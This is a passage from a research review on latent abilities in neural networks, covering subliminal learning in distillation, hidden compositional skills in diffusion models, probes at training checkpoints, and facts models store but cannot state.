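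Removing this small overlap from each step cut the students' accuracy to 10.1%, yet they matched the teacher's auxiliary logits on noise about as well as before. So a student could fit its training data without learning to recognise digits. What it learned depended both on the information in the teacher's outputs and on how its weights moved during training.

### Which parts of the networks have to match

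The theorem shows that a shared start is enough to push the student in the right direction, but not whether it is necessary. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving different parts of the student new random weights before distillation. They divided the digit network into its hidden layers and two "heads", which are final sets of weights that turn the last hidden layer's activations into outputs. The class head produces the ten digit logits, and the auxiliary head produces the others. They repeated each test 20 times.

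| Part of the student with new random weights | Accuracy on digits after distillation |
|---|---|
| None | Rises with the number of auxiliary outputs and approaches the teacher's |
| Either or both hidden layers | Lower, but recovers with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Class head | Chance, with any number of auxiliary outputs |

A student with entirely new hidden layers got 96.8% of digits right under the best conditions the researchers found, compared with the teacher's 96.9%. The student had 500 auxiliary outputs and trained on five million noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head so that neither would drift.

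Simple algebra shows why the hidden layers need not match. Each auxiliary output is a weighted sum of the 256 activations in the last hidden layer, and a shared auxiliary head gives teacher and student the same weights. With 500 different sums of 256 unknowns, the student can match them all only by reproducing the teacher's activations. If it also does so on real digits, a shared class head can turn the activations into the right answers. With ten auxiliary outputs, matching them fixes only 10 of the 256 dimensions, so the student recovers much less.

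The student's design could differ from the teacher's too. Distillation still worked when Brockers and colleagues removed a hidden layer from the student, added one, or replaced the student with a convolutional network, which scans an image for small local patterns. (The convolutional student learned better from smoothly varying noise than from independent random pixels.) But the student had to be about as flexible as the teacher. Very narrow students could not fit the teacher's outputs, and very wide ones fitted the outputs on noise but learned nothing that carried over to digits.

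When the student did start with the teacher's initial weights, it could learn digits from even a single auxiliary output. Its accuracy rose to about 83% as the researchers increased the number of noise images, then declined. But with only 1,000 noise images in each pass of training, accuracy levelled off at about 29% as they added more auxiliary outputs.

The class head matters because the student never trains it. A head with random weights is equally likely to assign any of its ten outputs to any digit, so accuracy averages 10% across such heads, even if the hidden layers separate the digits perfectly. A compatible head works because it has the same random initial weights as the teacher's. As the teacher trains, its hidden layers mostly adapt to its head, which keeps roughly its original direction, so the student's untrained copy still fits.

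These results also explain a failure that seemed to show that the student and teacher must start from the same weights. Li and colleagues' student scored 9.5% when its teacher had started from different weights, but that changed the heads as well as the hidden layer. Even with a fully shared start, accuracy collapsed when Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifted during training.

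A language model has one output layer for its whole vocabulary. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the weights for number tokens could act as the auxiliary head and the weights for animal tokens as the class head, but they did not test this.

### Encoded but not usable

Suppose a student's hidden layers match the teacher's, but its class head is random. Its activations contain the information needed to tell digits apart, yet it scores 10%. Copying in the teacher's class head, which has 2,570 parameters, would bring its accuracy close to the teacher's. The head alone could not have supplied the skill, since Li and colleagues' student had a compatible head before distillation and scored 8.4%. The hypothetical student's skill is therefore latent relative to a test that allows copying one head. Training a new head on labelled digits would be a weaker test, because the head, like a large probe,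 could learn part of the task itself.

The distillation that produced those hidden layers taught the student about digits through the teacher's outputs, since the noise images themselves contained nothing about digits. In the best case, the student received 500 numbers for each of five million images, or 2.5 billion numbers for a network with about 400,000 weights.

The owl experiment is closer to elicitation, since the student could already express a love of owls if someone told it to. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that training on the numbers mostly adds a fixed direction to the student's activations, close to the one the instruction adds to the teacher's. The effect of adding the teacher's direction to the original model predicted which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tested in Qwen, adding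 the direction had no effect on the model's favourite animal, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either.

Subliminal learning can also teach a language model something new. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no pretraining text could have covered. The student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to general requests, with digits and task-related words filtered out. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This result required training on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote learned to answer in the right format,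 but its predictions explained none of the variation.

Their letter-counting experiment cannot show whether training brought out an ability the student already had or taught it a new one. The student went from 27.3% to 59.8% correct after training on 11,000 of a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The best written instruction they tried raised the original model only to 29.8%, so prompting had not revealed most of the improvement. But the original model could already count letters to some extent, and 11,000 answers are enough to teach a model a lot.

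Different base models can learn very different amounts from the same data. A Qwen student could use a signal in the answers of a letter-counting Qwen teacher, but Nemotron, a different base model, could not. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron on those answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Nemotron was capable of learning the task, since training on labelled examples took it to 80.9%.

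As in the experiment with the missing 3s, the teachers' abilities and preferences had been visible in their behaviour all along. The digit teachers classified digits, and when Li and colleagues asked the teacher that preferred cats for its favourite animal 50 times, it named cats every time.

A student's new preference can be harder to find. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, although Tang, Anand and Paulo later produced it by fine-tuning all the weights of a small Pythia model.

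## Image generators that can combine concepts before prompts show it

In the distillation experiments, the teacher showed its ability before the student acquired it. A more direct way to look for latent abilities is to follow a single network through training and test each checkpoint in several ways. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) did this with small image generators. The models could draw a combination of size and colour that was missing from the training images about 2,000 steps before an ordinary prompt produced it. In some runs, an ordinary prompt never did.

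### Withholding small blue circles

The generators were diffusion models, like Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to training images. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a description. Here the description was four numbers, three for the amounts of red, green and blue and one for size. A small part of the network, the embedding module, turns these numbers into a longer list, which is the model's internal representation of the prompt.

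Each training image showed one circle in a random position. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and withheld small blue ones. A separate classifier, which made no errors on its own test images, labelled the colour and size of the circles that the models drew.

Park and colleagues tracked the models' progress on a graph they call concept space, which has one axis for each concept. At each checkpoint they prompted the models for small blue circles and plotted how blue and how small the results were on average, according to the classifier. A large red circle is at (0, 0) and a small blue one is at (1, 1).

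They also defined the concept signal, which measures how much an image changes when one concept changes:

σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here *z* is the list of concept values and *G* is the process that turns them into an image. If red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), the two colours differ by 0.8 in two of the three channels. If red is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), they differ by only 0.2 in those channels, so the signal for colour is a quarter as strong. Models learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger.

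Early in training, when asked for a small blue circle, the model drew something close to one of the training classes. It drew large blue circles if colour had the stronger signal and small red ones if size did. On the graph, its path first moved towards one of these wrong corners and then turned sharply towards the correct one, (1, 1).

Park and colleagues reproduced the turn with simple equations in which each coordinate moves towards a target. The target for the concept with the stronger signal is 1 from the start. The target for the other is

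1 / (1 + e^−(t − t₀))

which is 0.007 five units of time before t₀, 0.5 at t₀ and 0.993 five units after it. These equations describe the turn well, but they don't explain it, because the sudden change of target is built into them.

### Two ways to strengthen a request

The researchers suspected that at the turn the models could already combine the two concepts, but that ordinary requests were too weak to show it. They tested this in five training runs with two kinds of stronger request.

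The first is overprompting, which means requesting a more extreme colour than the training images contained. If the ordinary blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the prompt might specify (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The researchers tried five shades, including the ordinary one, and reported the best score.

The second, a linear latent intervention, changes the internal representation of the prompt:

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

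Here *h* is the original representation, h_blue is the part of it that points in the direction for blue, and h_large is the part that points in the direction for large. The researchers found each direction by running an extreme value, such as a vivid blue, through the model's embedding module. For example, if *h* is (2, 1), with "large" along the first axis and "blue" along the second, then h_large is (2, 0) and h_blue is (0, 1). With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the new representation is (1, 3), so the "large" component is halved and the "blue" component is tripled. The researchers tried four values of α and four of β.

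| Withheld combination | When stronger requests worked | When ordinary requests worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue circles | About 6,000 steps, in all five runs | About 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Blue triangles, with the colour hidden in half of the prompts for red triangles | About 1,000 steps | Three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps |
| Women wearing hats | Accuracy rose near 500,000 steps | Never, in 2 million steps |

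With the circles, both methods began to work at about the same step, when the path on the graph turned. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates a prompt's effect on the image, also helped only after the turn.

The last row comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers trained a model on men with and without hats and on women without them. Only the latent intervention made it draw women with hats. A second experiment with faces withheld smiling women. According to the paper's main text, the model learned to produce the missing combination, but according to an appendix, it had not fully done so after 2 million steps.

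### Why this is stronger evidence than distillation

Each of these tests used a checkpoint with fixed weights, whereas distillation changed the student's weights using a large amount of information from its teacher. The directions for "blue" and "large" came from the model itself. Choosing among 16 pairs of α and β takes four bits of information, and choosing among five shades takes less than three, which is far too little to teach a network to draw.

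Trying many settings and keeping the best can make a method look better than it is. But the same settings failed at earlier checkpoints, so neither the choice of settings nor the intervention could have supplied the ability, and something in the weights had changed by step 6,000. The experiment supports both the presence claim and the access claim from the start of this report, with a small and clearly stated extraction budget.

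The evidence is weaker for the explanation claim, that ordinary requests later succeeded because training released this ability. Park and colleagues tested this by putting the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the stronger ones. This suggests that the rest of the network was ready and only the embedding module needed more training. In other runs, the swap did not help. The swap also brings in weights from later training, so its extraction budget is much larger.

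The ability was also less hidden than the accuracy scores suggest. The researchers plotted the path in concept space from the model's responses to ordinary requests, and the turn was visible in that path. At step 6,000, an ordinary request may already have moved the circle's colour and size in the right direction, but not far enough for the classifier to count it as small and blue. If so, the stronger requests amplified a response that was already there, much as the change of bias did in the missing-3 experiment.

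The method can test only for an ability that someone has thought of, so it could not have listed everything the model was able to draw. The researchers knew they wanted small blue circles, so they strengthened "blue" and weakened "large". This gave the model little extra information, since the request already included the colour and the size. The stronger requests failed before step 6,000, but another intervention might have worked.

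### Larger generators

The circles were a very simple test, and Park and colleagues ran only a small demonstration on a full-sized generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4. Overprompting improved some unusual combinations of concepts, but they tested only the finished model, so the result cannot show whether the ability to combine those concepts developed before ordinary prompts could elicit it.

Two studies from 2026 tested withheld combinations in more detail, though only with ordinary prompts. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained models of about 90 million parameters on scenes with several objects. They argue that earlier successes depended on single objects and continuous colours, which gave a model a dense range of combinations to train on. In one test, the model had to draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours.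 In others, it had to combine a colour with a number of objects or with a position. Accuracy on withheld combinations fell as the researchers withheld more of them, even with 100,000 training images. The models did best with pairs of colours and worst with positions.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. Their models got around 40% of withheld combinations right when each shape appeared in about two colours, and all of them right when each appeared in six or more. In the experiment with circles, small circles had appeared in only one colour, which may be why ordinary requests were so unreliable.

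Neither study tried latent interventions. When their models failed, the missing combinations could have been latent or absent.

### Probes at successive checkpoints of language models

Researchers have looked for a similar delay in language models, mostly with probes. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Billa counted a task as acquired when the model got at least half of the answers right at three checkpoints in a row. At the last checkpoint before that, probes could extract the correct next token for all eight tasks, in all five model sizes tested. For example, one model with 1.8 million parameters never reversed a five-digit sequence correctly, but a probe on its activations got 73% of the tokens right.

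Billa cautions that this shows only that the information is present, not that the model can use it. The comparison also favours the probe, which is scored on each token, while the model must get its whole answer right. If errors were independent, a probe with 73% token accuracy would get all five digits right about 21% of the time. That is still better than the model, but the gap is much smaller.

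For some tasks, even that gap may not be real. In the parity task, the model spells out ODD or EVEN one letter at a time. A probe that guessed the first letter and then spelled the word correctly would get about one letter in seven wrong and score 86%. The probes scored between 87% and 94%. In other cases, the model was already close to the threshold, with 40 to 49% of its answers correct, so its behaviour already showed much of the ability.

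A probe can also do well on a network that has learned nothing, as Billa found when comparing two numbers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in OLMo 3 32B in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed the model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. But a probe on the untrained network, with random weights, was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of what the probe detected therefore came from the network's design rather than its training.

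He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, ran better controls. They gave Pythia-6.9B phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the logits for "are" and "is". After 512 of the model's 143,000 training steps, a probe on its activations identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was at chance. Probes on the prompt's words alone stayed near chance, so the activations must have contained something the model had learned about the nouns.

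One reason for the delay is that a model's last set of weights, the readout, also has to learn. The logit for a word is the dot product of the final activations, *h*, with that word's row of weights, *w*. The model prefers "are" when

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0

Suppose the final activations are (0.5, 1) for plural subjects and (0.5, −1) for singular ones. If the difference between the two rows is (1, 0), the result is 0.5 in both cases, so the model always chooses "are". A probe that reads the second number is right every time. If training changes the difference to (1, 1), the results become 1.5 and −0.5, so the model is also right every time.

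To test whether the readout's speed matters, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The gap between the probe and the model's output closed by step 1,024 when the readout learned at the normal rate or faster, and by step 2,048 when it learned at a rate four times slower. The final models performed almost equally well.

However, Pythia-6.9B lacked more than a working readout. When He and colleagues replaced the readout at step 512 with readouts from other checkpoints, even the best one left the model at chance. They showed that the information was present but found no way to make the model use it, so this is weaker evidence of a latent ability than the experiment with circles. Their test also covers only a choice between two words.

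### Steering at successive checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) report the closest parallel to the latent interventions in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They gave Pythia models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by some distracting words, and asked for the task paired with one of the names. When a model chose the wrong task, they steered its activations away from that answer and towards either the right answer or the answer that a probe had read from the model's activations. As a control, they used a random direction. The table shows the share of errors that each method corrected in Pythia-1.4B.

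| Training steps | Steering towards the right answer | Steering towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

At step 8,000, most of the corrections made with the first method depended on the researcher supplying the right answer, so that method alone does not show that the model already had the ability. An intervention that contains the answer cannot test whether the model can find it. The experiment with circles avoids this problem because the user already knows what the picture should contain, and the test is whether the model can draw it.

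Steering towards the probe's answer is a fairer test. At step 8,000, steering lowered the model's accuracy over all questions from 25.5% to 23.8%, because it also made some correct answers wrong. At the end of pretraining, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. The finished model therefore had a considerable latent ability to match names with tasks, if the method for eliciting it may use the labelled examples that trained the probe.

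These results don't show that the ability appeared internally before it appeared in behaviour. In a separate analysis, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear difference between when the probe's accuracy began to rise and when the model's did. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so it is hard to tell when its rise began. The evidence was clearer that the gap between the two accuracies widened during training. Some of the study's data and code are not yet public.

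An earlier checkpoint can also gain an ability because the intervention supplies what it lacks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied sudden improvements in Pythia models on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after an improvement. They then copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a transformer draws information from, into the earlier checkpoint. With patterns from up to 16 of the model's attention units, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the improvement.

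The copied patterns only determine where information comes from, so the earlier checkpoint must already have had much of what the task required. But it had not learned where to get that information, and the patterns supplied this for the given prompt. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the model had been held back by the need to learn these patterns. On that account, the last part of the ability was absent until the model learned it in training.

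## Facts a language model stores but cannot state

In the language models tested during pretraining, probes could read information from the activations before the models used it in their answers. Finished models can have a similar gap. Obscure facts are a good test because a model can't work out the author of a little-known book by reasoning, so it must have learned the name in training. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the facts that three finished models could express with the facts that a probe could read from their activations. The probe ranked possible answers better in every comparison. For some questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

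### Ranking a thousand answers

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. The researchers chose these types of question because they have one right answer and are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and one at a temperature of zero, and another language model marked them. For 64% of questions, the right answer from the dataset was not among the sampled answers, so the researchers added it.

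A single answer is a poor measure of knowledge, since it depends on chance and on the wording of the question. Gekhman and colleagues instead measure how well a model ranks the possible answers. They pair every right answer (there can be several phrasings) with every wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one, which they call full knowledge.

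The value of K depends on how one scores the answers. External methods use only the model's output probabilities. One uses the probability that the model writes the answer, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third uses the probability that the model replies "correct" when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether that answer is correct. The internal method applies a linear probe to the model's activations after the model has processed the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher for the internal method than for any external one.

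One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The table shows Gemma's scores for two right answers and four wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
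| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. This does not require much confidence, since the probe gives even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

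Over all the questions, K was 57% higher for the probe than for the best external method in Gemma and 14% higher in Llama. The average for the three models was 40%, which implies about 49% for Mistral. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The best external method was always to ask the model whether an answer was correct. Llama's gap was small because this method worked well for it. Llama could therefore often recognise a correct answer that it rarely wrote itself.

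For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the added right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples 95% of the time, so most of these answers were probably rarer than that. The ranking is unlikely to be luck, because the models gave over 200 different answers to the average question about a spouse, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

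The models answered 21.2% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the right one.

### Whether the probe learned the task

The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them.

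Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could also memorise almost any set of labels. Its high score is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

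*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. A probe that memorises badly could still learn a general rule from its training examples, and the control would not detect this.

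A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

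Gekhman and colleagues' design rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, although they did not use a control task. Their probe is linear, and none of its 2,000 training questions appears in the test. It was never trained on a label for the Volvo B58, so any specific information about that bus had to come from Gemma. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, since the answer for one spouse reveals the answer for the other.

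They also guarded against a probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer to a question, regardless of which answer is under test. They trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of zero, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave to the same question at a higher temperature. K also compares answers only within a question, so recognising easy questions does not raise a probe's score.

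A probe could still learn what a plausible answer looks like. For a question about the wife of a man with a Korean name, a Korean name is a better guess than a Swedish one, and a probe might learn this even if the model has stored nothing about the marriage. The wrong answers are the model's own guesses, and many of them are plausible too, which limits how much this can help the probe.

A more serious problem is that the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 4,000 labelled answers while the external methods got no examples. The paper's definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the researchers tried only three and did not optimise their prompts. Prompts can make a large difference. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) replaced written questions with bare lists of examples, such as a series of scientists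 and their birth years that ends with the name Einstein. These lists drew out 61% of the facts they tested in four models, compared with 45% for prompts written by people and 32% for prompts found by a program. Some of the knowledge that appeared hidden in *Inside-Out* may therefore need only a better prompt. It would then still be latent, but with a smaller extraction budget than the probe's.

One might avoid the problem by training a probe without labels, as in the studies mentioned at the start of this report that looked for directions tracking truth. A leading method gives a model the same question with the answers "yes" and "no", and looks for a probe that is confident about one of them and gives the two probabilities that add up to 1. Its cost for each question is

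[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this condition. Suppose a probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question that contains the letter *z*, and the reverse to every other question. Both terms are then zero, although the probe's output does not depend on the correct answers. In an experiment with film reviews, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Several probes trained without labels on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla learned to detect the extra word, and were no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Training without labels avoids the risk that a probe learns the task from the labels, but it does not ensure that the probe finds what the model knows.

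### Biographies a model can recite but not use

In *Inside-Out*, a probe could detect facts that the models did not express. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) describe a model that could state facts perfectly in one context and hardly at all in another. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, giving their birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and employer's city, in that order. They pretrained a small GPT-2-style model on only these biographies, so they knew exactly what its training data contained.

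The model memorised the text. Given a biography up to the point where a fact begins, it predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as which company a person worked for, and asked it about the other half. It answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the biographies.

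A larger model, with 682 million parameters, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed. When the researchers fine-tuned all its weights, it learned the answers about the first half of the people almost perfectly but still could not answer questions about the others. Varying the biographies during pretraining made a much bigger difference, as the table shows. The last column gives how often a nearly linear probe identified the employer at the first position tested in the biography, before any of the six facts appeared.

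| Pretraining text for each person | Correct answers after fine-tuning | Employer readable before any other fact |
|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| Five biographies in different words, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five biographies in different words and random orders | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The probes show where in the text the model encodes each fact. With a single biography per person, a probe could not identify the employer after the name, the birth date, the birth city or the university. It succeeded almost every time just before the employer's name, once the model had processed all the earlier facts. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding text. A link to the person's name was unnecessary because birth date and birth city together allow more than 13 million combinations,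 and so nearly always identify one person among 100,000. A question gives only the name, which isn't enough for the model to produce the employer.

When the order of the facts varies, the employer sometimes comes straight after the name, and the model can then predict it only from the name, which is also all that a question supplies. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by giving their models a name with no biography and using probes to read the six facts. The probes' accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. Similar probes succeeded on one model and failed on another, so the probes' own training could not have supplied the answers.

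The model does not need varied text about every person. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, left the other people with one each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the others rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had learned to attach facts to names from the celebrities' biographies, and it did the same for people with only one biography. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help. Adding questions to the pretraining data did. A model pretrained on one biography of each person, along with questions about half of them, answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly.

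By the definition used here, the employers in the first experiment were not latent relative to a budget of fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people. Anyone who could supply the start of a person's biography could get the employer from the model, but someone who has the biography can usually read the employer there.

### Recall outside the original context

Large commercial models seem to have a milder form of the same problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the roughly 100-word passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% without written or internal reasoning.

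Some of the gap between the facts a model encodes and the facts it knows must come from how the two terms are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each test would encode 99.8% of facts and know 81%. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a model that passes one test for a fact is more likely to pass the others.

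Comparing facts from popular and rarely visited Wikipedia pages avoids this problem. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% from popular ones. It could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from rarely visited pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result if popular facts appear in more varied wordings, but Calderon and colleagues could not inspect the training data to check.

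Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. None of the questions needed several steps of logic, but *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons why reasoning still helps. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the correct one easier to retrieve.

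### The reversal curse

A model may be able to answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot produce A when asked about B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes it partly to the direction of training, since "A is B" trains a language model to predict B from A but not A from B.

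*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on facts in only one direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. The model then scores the right answer to a reverse question no higher than any wrong one. The reverse fact is therefore absent from this model's weights.

Calderon and colleagues argue that large models do worse on reverse questions because they fail to recall facts they have encoded. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the researchers offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

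However, choosing the right answer from a list does not require a reverse association. If Oasis is one of the options, a model can check it using the forward fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. Reasoning may help in the same way if the model lists some bands and checks each one. The results show that large models can often get round the reversal curse, but not that they store facts in both directions.

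Even training that removes the failure may not teach the model a single fact it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. These models could answer reverse questions only if training had made them predict the first item, A, as well as the second, B. Probes and measurements of the activations suggested the models had stored the two directions as separate entries.

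### Stored, readable and usable

A fact is stored if a model can reproduce it from its weights in at least one context. It is readable if a probe can extract it from the activations that a given input produces, and usable if the model can state it in reply to a question that does not contain it. Models trained on the single biographies stored facts that were neither readable from a person's name nor usable in answers. In *Inside-Out*, some facts were readable but not usable, and the probe could read them only when the input included the right answer. As with the reverse questions, this tests recognition. It supports the claim that a model has information about the answer, but it cannot be used to find an answer that nobody has supplied.

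In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured how small a hint could make such facts usable. They gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them complete it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, depending on the model. But the hint itself supplies information. Someone who does not know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still guess Paris after being told it starts with P.

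To test whether the models recognised the right answer or were guessing, Sok and colleagues also gave four of them the start of a wrong answer of the same type, to which the model had given about the same probability as the right one. The models could often tell the two apart, but not reliably. They were more confident in continuing the right start in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They usually ranked their own wrong start above both. Searching over possible first letters without using the right answer helped little.

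Without the hint, Llama-3.1 8B still produced the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, when it could reason before answering and had 16 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model recall such answers reliably without adding new facts, provided that the right answer sometimes appears among the model's attempts. This training therefore would not directly help with the 7.2% of questions in *Inside-Out* where a probe ranked the right answer first but 1,000 samples never contained it, unless reasoning or a better prompt first made the model produce it.

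## Networks whose test accuracy jumps late in training

Allen-Zhu and Li's model memorised its biographies but could not answer questions about them. Some networks that memorise their training examples learn to handle new ones with further training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of examples generated by simple rules. In some cases, accuracy on new examples rose from chance to 100% long after the network had fitted its training set, an effect they called grokking.

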